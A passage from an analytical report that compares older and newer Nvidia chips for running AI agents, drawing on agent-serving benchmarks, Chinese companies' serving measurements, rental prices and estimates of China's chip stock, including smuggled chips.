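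Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes how the firm turned these recordings into a count of agents. It set three levels of service for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the lowest, three quarters of the requests had to receive at least 20 tokens per second, and 95 percent had to receive their first token within 10 seconds. The middle level required 60 tokens per second with a 5-second limit, and the highest required 180 with a 3-second limit. For each level, the firm doubled the number of simulated agents until the system missed a target. It then searched between the last number that passed and the first that failed to find the highest passing number.

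Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. It reports 61,400 and 2,600 agents per megawatt, a ratio of about 24, which NVIDIA describes as up to 20 times. The per-megawatt ratio is smaller because each GB300 uses more power, about 940 watts compared with 540 for an H200 (agents per chip divided by agents per megawatt). If power use differs by the same factor in AgentX, NVIDIA's per-megawatt ratio of 15 there corresponds to about 26 per chip.

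For someone who owns older chips, the per-chip ratio matters most as long as there is enough electricity to run them. The ratio per megawatt matters if power is scarce. Cost per token is more useful to a buyer, because it includes the price of the chips, which the owner has already paid.

At 1.4 agents per chip, a server with eight H200s runs only about 11 agents, which looks low even for these chips. NVIDIA says such a server has room for about 3.1 million tokens of V4 Pro's cache, and 11 agents at the maximum length of 131,000 tokens would use less than half of that. Something other than memory capacity probably limited the H200s, such as slow processing, the time limit for the first token or the configuration. The ratio of 41 compares a GB300 configuration that NVIDIA tuned and submitted with an H200 configuration that Artificial Analysis wrote itself, and the firm warns that the H200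 may have more room for improvement for that reason.

By November, Artificial Analysis had changed its method. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it now measures each system at a fixed set of loads and plots total throughput against speed per request, much as SemiAnalysis does. It also adjusts the results for rental prices.

Neither benchmark runs the agents' tools. Artificial Analysis inserts delays of at most 5 seconds, with a median of about 1 second, and SemiAnalysis shortens any pause over five minutes. The simulated agents therefore spend most of their time reading or writing. Automated researchers may wait hours for a training run, so a server could support more of them than either benchmark suggests, provided it can store their caches while they wait.

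### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the world's chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch built a new index because inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces the index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

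A chip's rating in GB300-equivalents is its estimated performance on a modeled agent workload divided by a GB300's performance on the same workload. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. An H100 therefore counts as 0.04 of a GB300 for running agents, but as 0.4 by arithmetic speed.

The index gives a very different picture of growth. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose the world has only H100s and GB300s. For the same amount of arithmetic speed, GB300s have 25 ÷ 2.5 = 10 times the agent capacity. Let the stock start with 100 units of arithmetic speed, 62 in H100s and 38 in GB300s:

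agent capacity at the start = 62 × 1 + 38 × 10 = 442.

During the year, buyers add 160 units, all of them GB300s. Arithmetic speed grows 2.6-fold to 260 units, and

agent capacity at the end = 62 × 1 + 198 × 10 = 2,042,

which is 4.6 times as much. The starting share of 38 percent is chosen to match Li's result, and the real stock has many more types of chip. But the example also shows what happens to the older chips. At the end of the year, the H100s still have 24 percent of the arithmetic speed and only 3 percent of the agent capacity.

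### Where the newer chips' lead comes from

The tests give these ratios between newer and older chips:

| Chips | Basis of comparison | Lead of the newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 over H100 | 8-bit arithmetic speed, per chip | 2.5 times |
| GB300 over H100 | Inference Performance Index, per chip | 25 times |
| GB300 over H200 | AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro, per chip | 41 times |
| GB300 over H200 | AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro, per megawatt | 24 times |
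| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro, per megawatt | up to 15 times |
| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost per token | up to 10 times |
| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, Kimi K3, per megawatt | up to 80 times |
| B300 over H100 | AgentX, Qwen3.5, per dollar | 12 times |

Compared with the H100, the GB300 has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, 3.4 times the memory capacity and 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. No single specification explains a 25-fold lead, so several advantages must combine to produce it. An owner of older chips can copy some of them.

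**Number formats.** Blackwell chips can do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. The B300's TPP of 56,000 implies a 4-bit speed of about 14,000 trillion operations per second, or seven times the H100's 8-bit speed. An 8-bit count therefore leaves out much of the GB300's advantage in arithmetic. The AgentX comparison on Qwen3.5 includes this advantage because the B300 ran the model in a 4-bit format. Older chips can get only the smaller part of the benefit, by storing weights in 4 bits and expanding them before use.

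**Memory capacity.** The clearest evidence comes from comparing two Blackwell chips, the B200 and the B300, which has 50 percent more memory. Quilici and colleagues found that, when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a server with eight B200s had room for about 22 million tokens of cache, and one with eight B300s had room for 43 million. The model's weights take up the same space in both servers, so all the additional memory can go to the cache. With 384 sessions, the B300 server had 91 percent of the text it needed in the chips' own cache, compared with only 73 percent for the B200 server with 196 sessions.

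The same effect is much stronger for the H200. V4 Pro nearly fills the memory of an H200 server, so although a B300 server has 1.9 times as much memory, it has about 14 times as much room for caches.

When chips have too little memory, an operator can spread the model over more servers, choose a smaller model, or move caches to the server's ordinary memory or to solid-state drives. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested caching on solid-state drives with V4 Pro on eight B300s, running 512 agent sessions at a time for eight hours. Nexithon Technologies reports that, with the drives, the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens as with the chips' memory alone. Without the drives, 60 percent of its prefill work went into text it had already processed.

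The drives would work with older chips too, and H20s might gain the most because their prefill is slow. But Quilici and colleagues found that moving caches to ordinary memory made H200 users wait unreasonably long when many sessions were active. Such waits are a serious problem for a programmer at a keyboard, but less so for an agent working overnight.

Nexithon Technologies reports that the index gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server. The two use the same silicon, so the difference comes mostly from the larger group of linked chips. In a rack, operators can spread a model's experts over many chips without sending data through a slow network. That leaves each chip more room for caches and lets the group serve larger batches. If the factor of 1.9 is right, the other causes account for a roughly 13-fold lead over the H100.

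An owner of H800s or H20s cannot join several servers into one NVLink group, but doesn't always need to. Quilici and colleagues found that B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput per dollar than NVLink racks on MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights. The best setup used only two B300s for each copy of the model. In the racks, the software that assigns requests to chips was a bottleneck. NVLink between servers matters most for models that are too large for one server.

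doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) best isolates the effect of software, because the hardware stayed the same. The company used its Maxwell system to optimize the serving code for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. On AgentX, peak throughput rose to three times that of vLLM, and the B200s beat every comparable published result for GB300s. Smaller changes can also have large effects. SGLang's developers made servers alternate more evenly between reading and writing, which raised V4 Pro's output on AgentX by 141 percent but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

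Owners of older chips can copy software more easily than anything else on this list, but not all of it transfers unchanged. Better rules for keeping caches or assigning requests can work on any chip. On eight H200s, for example, a new set of routing rules increased AgentX throughput by about 8 percent. The low-level code that does the arithmetic needs separate tuning for each generation. Quilici and colleagues attribute Hopper's poor results on Kimi K3 partly to NVIDIA and vLLM's maintainers not having focused on it. A company with tens of thousands of H800s or H20s has good reason to do that tuning itself, and its results could be much better than the public benchmarks, although further tuning would improve the newer chips too.

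### Why arithmetic counts err in both directions

The specifications suggest that counting chips by arithmetic speed undervalues the H20, which has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but generated about 25% more tokens in the earlier long-context example. The benchmarks suggest that the same method overvalues Hopper chips relative to newer ones. Both can be true because the H20 and H100 are both Hopper chips, so the first comparison doesn't involve newer chips.

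The H20 and H100 use the same number formats, come in the same size of server and can run much of the same software. The H20 is slower at arithmetic but has more and faster memory. An arithmetic count leaves out the memory, so it understates the H20 relative to the H100. The GB300 has better memory, number formats and links between chips than either, and engineers have tuned more of the recent software for it. An arithmetic count leaves out nearly all of these advantages, so it makes the GB300's lead look much too small.

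The comparisons can be combined into rough values for the chips in this report. Only the H100's value for agents comes from Epoch AI's index. The others are extrapolations that multiply 0.04 by each chip's performance relative to the H100:

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (GB300 = 1) | Agent capacity (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| H800 | 0.40 | 0.04 or slightly less |
| H20 | 0.06 | 0.006 to 0.05 |
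| A100 | 0.13 | 0.013 to 0.024 |

The low ends of the H20 and A100 ranges assume that arithmetic speed limits all of the work. The high ends assume that only decode with long contexts matters, as in the earlier Llama example. Agents that reuse most of their input should be closer to the high end, but a model with compressed attention, such as DeepSeek's, moves the H20 back toward the low end. The A100's range is also optimistic for models that depend on 8-bit floating point, which the chip lacks.

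Even at the high end, the H20's agent capacity is slightly below its arithmetic value. Arithmetic counts therefore overvalue all four chips relative to the GB300, but the error is tenfold for the H100 and H800 and may be very small for the H20. Switching from H100-equivalents to GB300-equivalents would shrink the count for a stock of H800s far more than for a stock of H20s.

### Which chips the firms tested

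None of the agent results in this section comes from an A100, H800 or H20. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists the A100, H100 and H200 among the chips in its wider collection, but not the H800 or H20. The chips that Quilici and colleagues name for AgentX don't include the A100. The first round of AA-AgentPerf covered the H200, B300, GB300 and AMD's MI355X.

Some of the missing chips closely resemble chips that the firms did test. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100, so H100 results should apply well to it, except where a model depends heavily on NVLink. The 141 GB version of the H20 has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the H200, so with the same software it should handle no more than the H200's 1.4 agents per chip in AA-AgentPerf. The A100 has no close match among the tested chips, because the H100 differs from it in arithmetic speed, bandwidth and number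 formats.

The H20 might do considerably worse than the H200 because the first token must arrive within 10 seconds. If a server loses the cache of an agent with 131,000 tokens of history, it has to process the whole history again. The computation with V4 Pro's weights alone would take at least 0.8 seconds on eight H200s and 5.4 seconds on eight H20s. If two such requests arrived together, the H20 server would miss the limit on the second, and it would fail the test if more than 5 percent of all requests missed the limit. An automated researcher that can wait a minute for its next reply would not need this limit, and without it the H20's result would depend more on its memory.

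## What companies report from running and renting these chips

Several Chinese companies that run H800s and H20s have published their own measurements, which partly fill the gap in the benchmarks. But companies rarely publish disappointing results.

### DeepSeek's H800 servers in early 2025

The most complete account covers the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, when DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models entirely on H800s. R1 is a version of V3 trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight chips, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The servers took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a server processed about 73,700 input tokens per second or generated about 14,800 output tokens per second.

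These figures are enough to work out how DeepSeek divided its servers. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

writing: 168 billion ÷ (14,800 × 86,400) ≈ 131 servers,

reading: 608 billion ÷ (73,700 × 86,400) ≈ 95 servers.

Together they come to roughly the reported average, which suggests that the speeds are averages over the day and not peaks. The reading speed includes input that DeepSeek had already processed, 56.3 percent of the total, for which it loaded the results from disk. A server therefore read only about 32,200 tokens of new text per second.

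Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second. At that speed, a writing server handled about 700 replies at once, or nearly 90 per chip. DeepSeek handled this many by spreading the model's experts over many servers. It hid the resulting network delays by alternating half-batches, as described earlier.

The large batches also depended on short conversations. The average context was 4,989 tokens, and V3 needs about 70 KB of cache per token, so 90 replies took up about 31 GB on each chip. At AgentX's median input of 142,000 tokens, the same space would hold the caches of three agents. DeepSeek's users sent only 3.6 input tokens for every output token, compared with 320 in AgentX. The speeds are good evidence about H800s serving chat, but simple division can't convert them into a number of research agents.

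DeepSeek moved some of these servers from inference to research and training at night, when demand fell, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Peak use exceeded average use by about 51 servers, so an average of about 410 H800s were free for other work.

### Large models on H20s

Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran R1 on the 96 GB version of the H20. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with inputs of 4,096 tokens, a server reading input processed 16,500 tokens per second and a server writing output produced 5,700 tokens per second.

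Ant Group needed a different setup from DeepSeek's because its H20 servers had half the network capacity of an H800 server but more than twice the NVLink speed. Its engineers kept each copy of the model on few servers, using one for reading and two for writing. About half of the traffic between experts stayed on NVLink with 16 chips in a writing group, compared with a quarter with 32 chips. At 32 requests per chip, the smaller group wrote 675 tokens per second per chip and the larger one wrote 585.

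DeepSeek's method of alternating half-batches also worked poorly on H20s. It helped only at about 64 requests per chip or more, and with that many requests the chip's limited computing power made each reply too slow for Ant Group's customers. The engineers instead overlapped communication and computing within a single batch, which gained 8 to 10 percent.

Ant Group sells three levels of service, which trade speed for each user against total output per chip. When each token must arrive within 30 milliseconds, a chip handles 12 requests at once and generates 423 tokens per second. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, it handles 32 requests and generates 675 tokens per second, and with 70 milliseconds, it handles 48 and generates 714. Moving from 50 to 70 milliseconds allows 50 percent more requests but adds only 6 percent more output, because computing and communication are both close to their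 limits. Even for research agents that can tolerate slower responses, relaxing the limit beyond 50 milliseconds therefore gains little.

For comparison, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, using the same serving program, SGLang, with 2,000-token inputs. The H20 server processed input about a third as fast and generated output about a quarter as fast.

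*Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (LMSYS, August 2026) reports Ant Group engineers' results for the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. The engineers used 96 GB H20s for reading prompts, which needs little lasting storage, and 141 GB H20s for writing responses. With 16 requests per chip and 4,000 tokens of context, a writing server produced about 4,670 tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of context, it still produced 4,150, or about 32 per request, because V4 Pro's cache is so small.

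At that setting, two servers handled 256 long requests at once, or 16 per chip. The total agrees with the earlier estimate, based on specifications, that two H20 servers could hold a few hundred such agents. By comparison, Artificial Analysis found 1.4 agents per chip for the H200. The main difference is that Ant Group measured only writing, on synthetic prompts, while Artificial Analysis also counted reading and set a time limit for the first token.

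Agents running on H20s could need far more chips for reading than for writing. Two of the 96 GB servers together took 8 seconds to read 128,000 tokens, or about 8,200 tokens per second each. If the agents have 320 input tokens per output token, as in AgentX, and the system has already processed 95 percent of the input, each output token requires reading 16 new tokens. The two writing servers produce 8,300 tokens per second, so the system would need 16 more servers to read about 133,000 tokens per second. If it can reuse 99 percent of the input, three are enough. The number of research agents that a stock of H20s can run may therefore depend more on how well the operator stores and reuses caches than on any of the chip's published specifications.

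Tuning raised output from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip, at 4,000 tokens of context and 32 requests per chip. The gains came from better speculative decoding, better placement of experts and faster low-level code. Storing the experts in 4 bits and shrinking an auxiliary store let 3.9 times as many tokens fit in memory. The engineers checked the model's accuracy on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, where it scored 95.5 percent against a pass mark of 95. This is a weak test of whether the changes harm the model's performance over a long agent session.

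The H20 compares better in LMSYS's results for a single request. Eight 141 GB H20s generated 271 tokens per second, against 383.7 on B300s, although the B300 has about 46 times the arithmetic speed in the formats used. The B300 figure comes from a different test. A single request also leaves nearly all of a B300's arithmetic capacity idle, so an owner running many agents would see a much larger gap.

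Some models barely run on some servers. *BatchGen* (2026) compared systems on a server with eight H20s, and only its own could finish a run of Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2. SGLang's *DeepSeek R1* guide lists 16 A100s or A800s for R1 with 8-bit integer weights, though eight A100s can hold a 4-bit version.

### Dividing the work between chip types

If H20s are good at reading memory and poor at arithmetic, an owner of several types of chip can give each the work that suits it. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Infer*, describe a system from TikTok's owner ByteDance that does this inside every layer of the model. They also list what each chip offers for its price:

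| Chip | Relative purchase price | Memory bandwidth per unit of price (GB/s) | 16-bit arithmetic per unit of price (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.85 | 2,214 | 80 |
| A800 | 2.26 | 902 | 138 |
| H800 | 5.28 | 650 | 187 |
| L40S | 1.08 | 800 | 335 |

ByteDance ran attention, which depends on memory bandwidth, on H20s and the experts on L40S chips, a cheaper Nvidia model with 48 GB of slow memory. Many attention chips send work to the same experts, so each expert gets a batch large enough to keep its chip's arithmetic units busy. The system also splits requests into at least three small batches that move back and forth between the two groups of chips, so neither group sits idle waiting for the other. Decode throughput per unit of hardware cost was up to 1.86 times that of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving program, on H20s alone.

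It is unclear how much of this gain comes from mixing chips. The same system beat TensorRT-LLM by 1.28 to 1.90 times per chip on a cluster made up only of 80 GB Ampere chips with 400 GB/s links, the same link speed as the A800's. So the new software, which also works on A800s, may account for most of the improvement. The test traffic was also very unlike an agent's, with a median of 571 input tokens and 159 output tokens.

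Another option is to put writing and training on different chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training then adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the attempts on 32 H20s in one data center and the training on H800s in another. For a model with 7 billion weights, throughput per unit of hardware cost was 1.23 to 1.31 times that of an all-H800 setup. The two sites mainly exchanged finished attempts and new weights, so an ordinary dedicated line was enough. The tasks were coding and mathematics problems with long answers, which suit the H20 because most of the work is writing.

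Agents that take many turns fit this pattern less well. *RollArt* compares six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same, on an 8-billion-weight model. In a simple game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the time the H20s took, because each turn adds new text for the model to process. In mathematics tasks with long reasoning and fewer than five turns, the H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the time the H800s took. Software engineering tasks, the closest of these to automated research, take 30 to 50 turns and so fall in the same category as the game.

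On a mix of tasks, using only H20s for the attempts was the slowest of three setups with equal cost. The fastest setup combined 64 H800s with 24 H20s and sent each task to the type of chip that suited it. Its training steps were 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as with 208 H20s, and 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as with 72 H800s. Alibaba also used the system for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a large model for Qoder, its coding product. In that run, the training chips sat idle for up to 62 percent of a step because too few attempts had finished.

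Moonshot and Tsinghua University applied the same idea to serving users in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). The paper considers a trillion-weight model and requests averaging 27,000 input tokens, with 1,024 output tokens each. On 96 H20s in twelve servers, the best split uses nine servers to read input and three to write output. The whole cluster completes 2.11 requests per second, or about 180 output tokens per second per server. Ant Group's servers each wrote thousands of tokens per second, but that figure excluded the servers that read the input.

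Replacing 32 of the H20s with H200s, which read the long inputs, raises throughput by 54 percent, but only by about 15 percent at equal cost. In the best plan, the H200s read only inputs above 19,400 tokens, about half of all requests. If they read every input, they become the bottleneck, and the gain over the all-H20 cluster falls from 54 to 16 percent. Moonshot calculated these results from measured speeds and did not measure the throughput of the complete system.

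Running reading and writing on separate chips isn't always faster than sharing them, even when the chips are identical. *PEARL* (2026) tested this on 16 chips running software engineering agents. The best split was 9.7 percent faster than shared chips at a batch size of 32 but 6.1 percent slower at 96. The best ratio of reading to writing chips also changed with the batch size.

The published results can be turned into rough values for one H20, in units of one H100 or H800:

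| Basis of comparison | Compared with | Value of one H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | H100 or H800 | 0.15 |
| Game with many turns, *RollArt* | H800 | 0.18 at the lowest |
| DeepSeek-R1, writing | H100 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reading | H100 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, writing | H800 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reading new text | H800 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics with few turns, *RollArt* | H800 | 0.42 to 0.68 |
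| Peak memory bandwidth | H100 or H800 | 1.19 |

The measured values all fall between the arithmetic ratio and the bandwidth ratio, and the H20 does not match the H800 in any of them. The earlier example in which the H20 beat the H100 left out reading and used a model with a much larger cache than DeepSeek's.

None of these values is precise. The R1 rows compare different companies' tests, which used different input lengths. DeepSeek's H800 figures are also averages over real traffic, while Ant Group's come from a stress test. The rows from *RollArt* are based on the assumption that output grows in proportion to the number of chips, which probably undervalues the H20, since six chips shared the same batch as two. Still, for agents with many turns, 0.2 to 0.5 seems more reasonable than 1.2.

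### What rents and shortages reveal

DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per hour for an H800, which put its daily cost at $87,072, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. The $0.20 per million output tokens that LMSYS calculated for its H100 servers implies the same rent. StepFun, as mentioned earlier, assumed $2 for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. With the writing speeds above, a million output tokens of R1 then cost

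H800: 8 × $2 ÷ (14,800 × 3,600 ÷ 1 million) ≈ $0.30,

H20: 8 × $0.80 ÷ (5,700 × 3,600 ÷ 1 million) ≈ $0.31.

The H20's assumed 2025 rent is 40 percent of the H800's, and its token output is also about 40 percent of the H800's. If the assumed rents were close to market rates, rents followed token output rather than arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth alone. Purchase prices fit this pattern too, since Zhong and colleagues put the cost of an H20 server at about 35 percent of that of an H800 server.

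Rents are weaker evidence about research agents because they depend on what most customers run, and chat involves reading much less text per output token than agent work does. If H20s cost the same to rent per unit of chat output as other chips, they would be a poor choice for agents that read a lot of new text and a good one for agents that reason at length. Rents also depend on supply. If a new export rule made H20s scarcer and doubled their rent, each chip could still run only as many agents as before. For a company that already owns its chips, the rent matters mainly as the income it gives up by using them for research.

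Somala reports in *Ban the H20* that ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies sharply increased their H20 orders after DeepSeek released its models. Somala also argued in 2025 that many chips bought during China's 2023 rush to build language models were underused, and that they could run inference even in small, scattered clusters.

By late 2026, the companies were complaining that they had too little computing power. On November 16, the US government announced that data centers outside the United States would need a license to provide significant computing power to Chinese customers. These data centers supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Two days later, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the loss could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model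 and that it "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centers. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance.

Executives who say this to investors have a reason to blame outside events for delays, and they did not say which chips they lack. Still, if older chips at home could easily replace the rented ones, the new rule would not threaten Tencent's model development. The older chips are either already in use or not good enough for this work. If they are in use, a company can run research agents on its H20s and A800s only by taking them away from customers or other projects.

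An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the shortage because they invested early in their own data centers and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals.

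## How many of these chips exist, and how the total changes with the unit

Nvidia doesn't publish sales by chip model, and Chinese companies rarely say how many chips they own. High-Flyer, the trading firm behind DeepSeek, is one of the few whose stock of older chips is known. It had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. For nearly everything else, analysts must estimate the numbers from company accounts, customs records and court cases.

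### From revenue to chips

Revenue is the best evidence for legal sales. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. The steps are easy to retrace for the H20. In the year to January 2025, computing revenue was $102.3 billion, and H20s brought in about 13 percent of it at about $12,200 each. In spring 2025, Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth at about $11,400 each:

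0.13 × $102.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips,

$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 0.40 million chips.

ChinaTalk, which uses Epoch AI's data, lists 1,495,352 H20s, almost exactly the sum of these two numbers. Analysts cited by Reuters also put 2024 shipments at about a million.

These figures are for deliveries, because Nvidia books revenue only when it hands over the hardware. Orders can be much larger. The US government lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then limited imports and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). For simplicity, Epoch AI's Chinese total includes about $500 million of H20s, or roughly 44,000 chips, that a customer outside China bought.

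The counts for the other three chips are less certain. ChinaTalk lists 121,077 A800s and 116,423 H800s, but Nvidia never reported revenue for either. Epoch AI infers both from China's share of data-center sales at the time, about 19 percent, so the split between them depends on a guess about which one buyers preferred. At Epoch AI's prices, moving $1 billion of spending from H800s to A800s would remove about 34,000 H800s and add about 82,000 A800s.

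The A100 count, 197,789, is the least precise. It relies on an estimate that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of all A100s before October 2022. ChinaTalk describes the count as covering two years of sales, but Epoch AI's data start in 2022, so it may miss chips bought earlier.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says its 90 percent ranges typically extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. One check on the estimates is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips.

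The research firm IDC has a much higher count for China, 2.2 million Nvidia cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. IDC's figure for Huawei, 812,000 chips, is close to Epoch AI's 800,000 for 2025. Epoch AI counts only Nvidia's main AI chips, so the gap for Nvidia probably comes from cheaper cards that IDC includes.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling from two sides. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, through the end of 2025.

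Two cases make up almost 90 percent of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million of it into the country. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved in court that the missing 50,000 went to China.

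Epoch AI discounts these cases because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade, with a median of 25 percent, and bases this range partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Following an earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives about 700,000 H100e. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the detection rate is little more than a guess.

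Trade records also show signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and says its tally almost certainly understates the volume.

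ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling, 452,000 H100e, is lower than Epoch AI's partly because ChinaTalk counts fewer chips, 378,000 compared with 466,000. ChinaTalk also assumes that Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e, made up a smaller share of the chips smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI assumes they made up about half.

### ChinaTalk's total and its cross-check

ChinaTalk adds up every source of computing power that Chinese companies can use:

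| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A companion article puts the total at about 2.7 million. The A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s make up only 441,000 of that, or about 16 percent. More than a third of the total is in other countries, largely in Southeast Asian data centers with much newer chips, and Chinese companies could lose access to that share under the license rule of November 2026.

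The companion article, also by ChinaTalk, starts from the work that the chips do. Its author, Nick Corvino, estimates that China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running at all times. Deployed inference chips are busy perhaps 55 percent of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e. Training adds 128,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment:

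(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

The two authors compared results only after finishing, but their agreement is weak evidence because the 20 percent figure comes from conversations and common opinion. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent, 1.9 million.

The estimate of how many chips the work requires is also uncertain. For business customers, Corvino assumes that an H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour, or 220 per second. Ant Group's H20s each count as only 0.15 H100e, but they generated about 700 tokens per second per chip in the stress test described earlier. If Chinese companies run their servers nearly that efficiently, they need far fewer chips than Corvino calculates.

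A comment under ChinaTalk's first article mentions another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without the rented chips.

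### The same stock in three units

All these totals measure arithmetic speed. To recount the legal Nvidia stock by memory, we can apply the ratios worked out earlier. A million H20s are about 150,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and about 1.2 million by either memory measure. An A100 or A800 counts as 0.315 of an H100 by arithmetic speed, 0.60 by bandwidth and 1 by capacity, and an H800 counts as 1 by all three. Multiplying by ChinaTalk's counts gives:

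| Chip | Number in China | H100s by arithmetic speed | H100s by memory bandwidth | H100s by memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 118,000 | 198,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 121,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,785,000 | 1,794,000 |
| Total | 1,931,000 | 441,000 | 2,092,000 | 2,230,000 |

The total is about five times as large by memory as by arithmetic speed, and the H20 accounts for nearly all of the difference. It makes up half of the stock by arithmetic speed and 85 percent by bandwidth. The choice of unit changes the total more than the likely error in the counts does. If the H20 count were off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the bandwidth total would still be between 1.5 and 3 million.

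Some chips differ from the versions in the table. The first A100s had only 40 GB of memory, and some H20s have 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. If a quarter of the H20s were the larger version, total bandwidth would rise by about 4 percent and total memory capacity by about 9 percent.

For smuggled chips the unit hardly matters, because smugglers prefer top models, which have fast arithmetic and good memory. Epoch AI's assumptions about the mix imply roughly 280,000 Hopper chips, 140,000 Blackwells and 29,000 A100s. By bandwidth, that is

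280,000 × 1 + 140,000 × 2.39 + 29,000 × 0.60 ≈ 630,000 H100s

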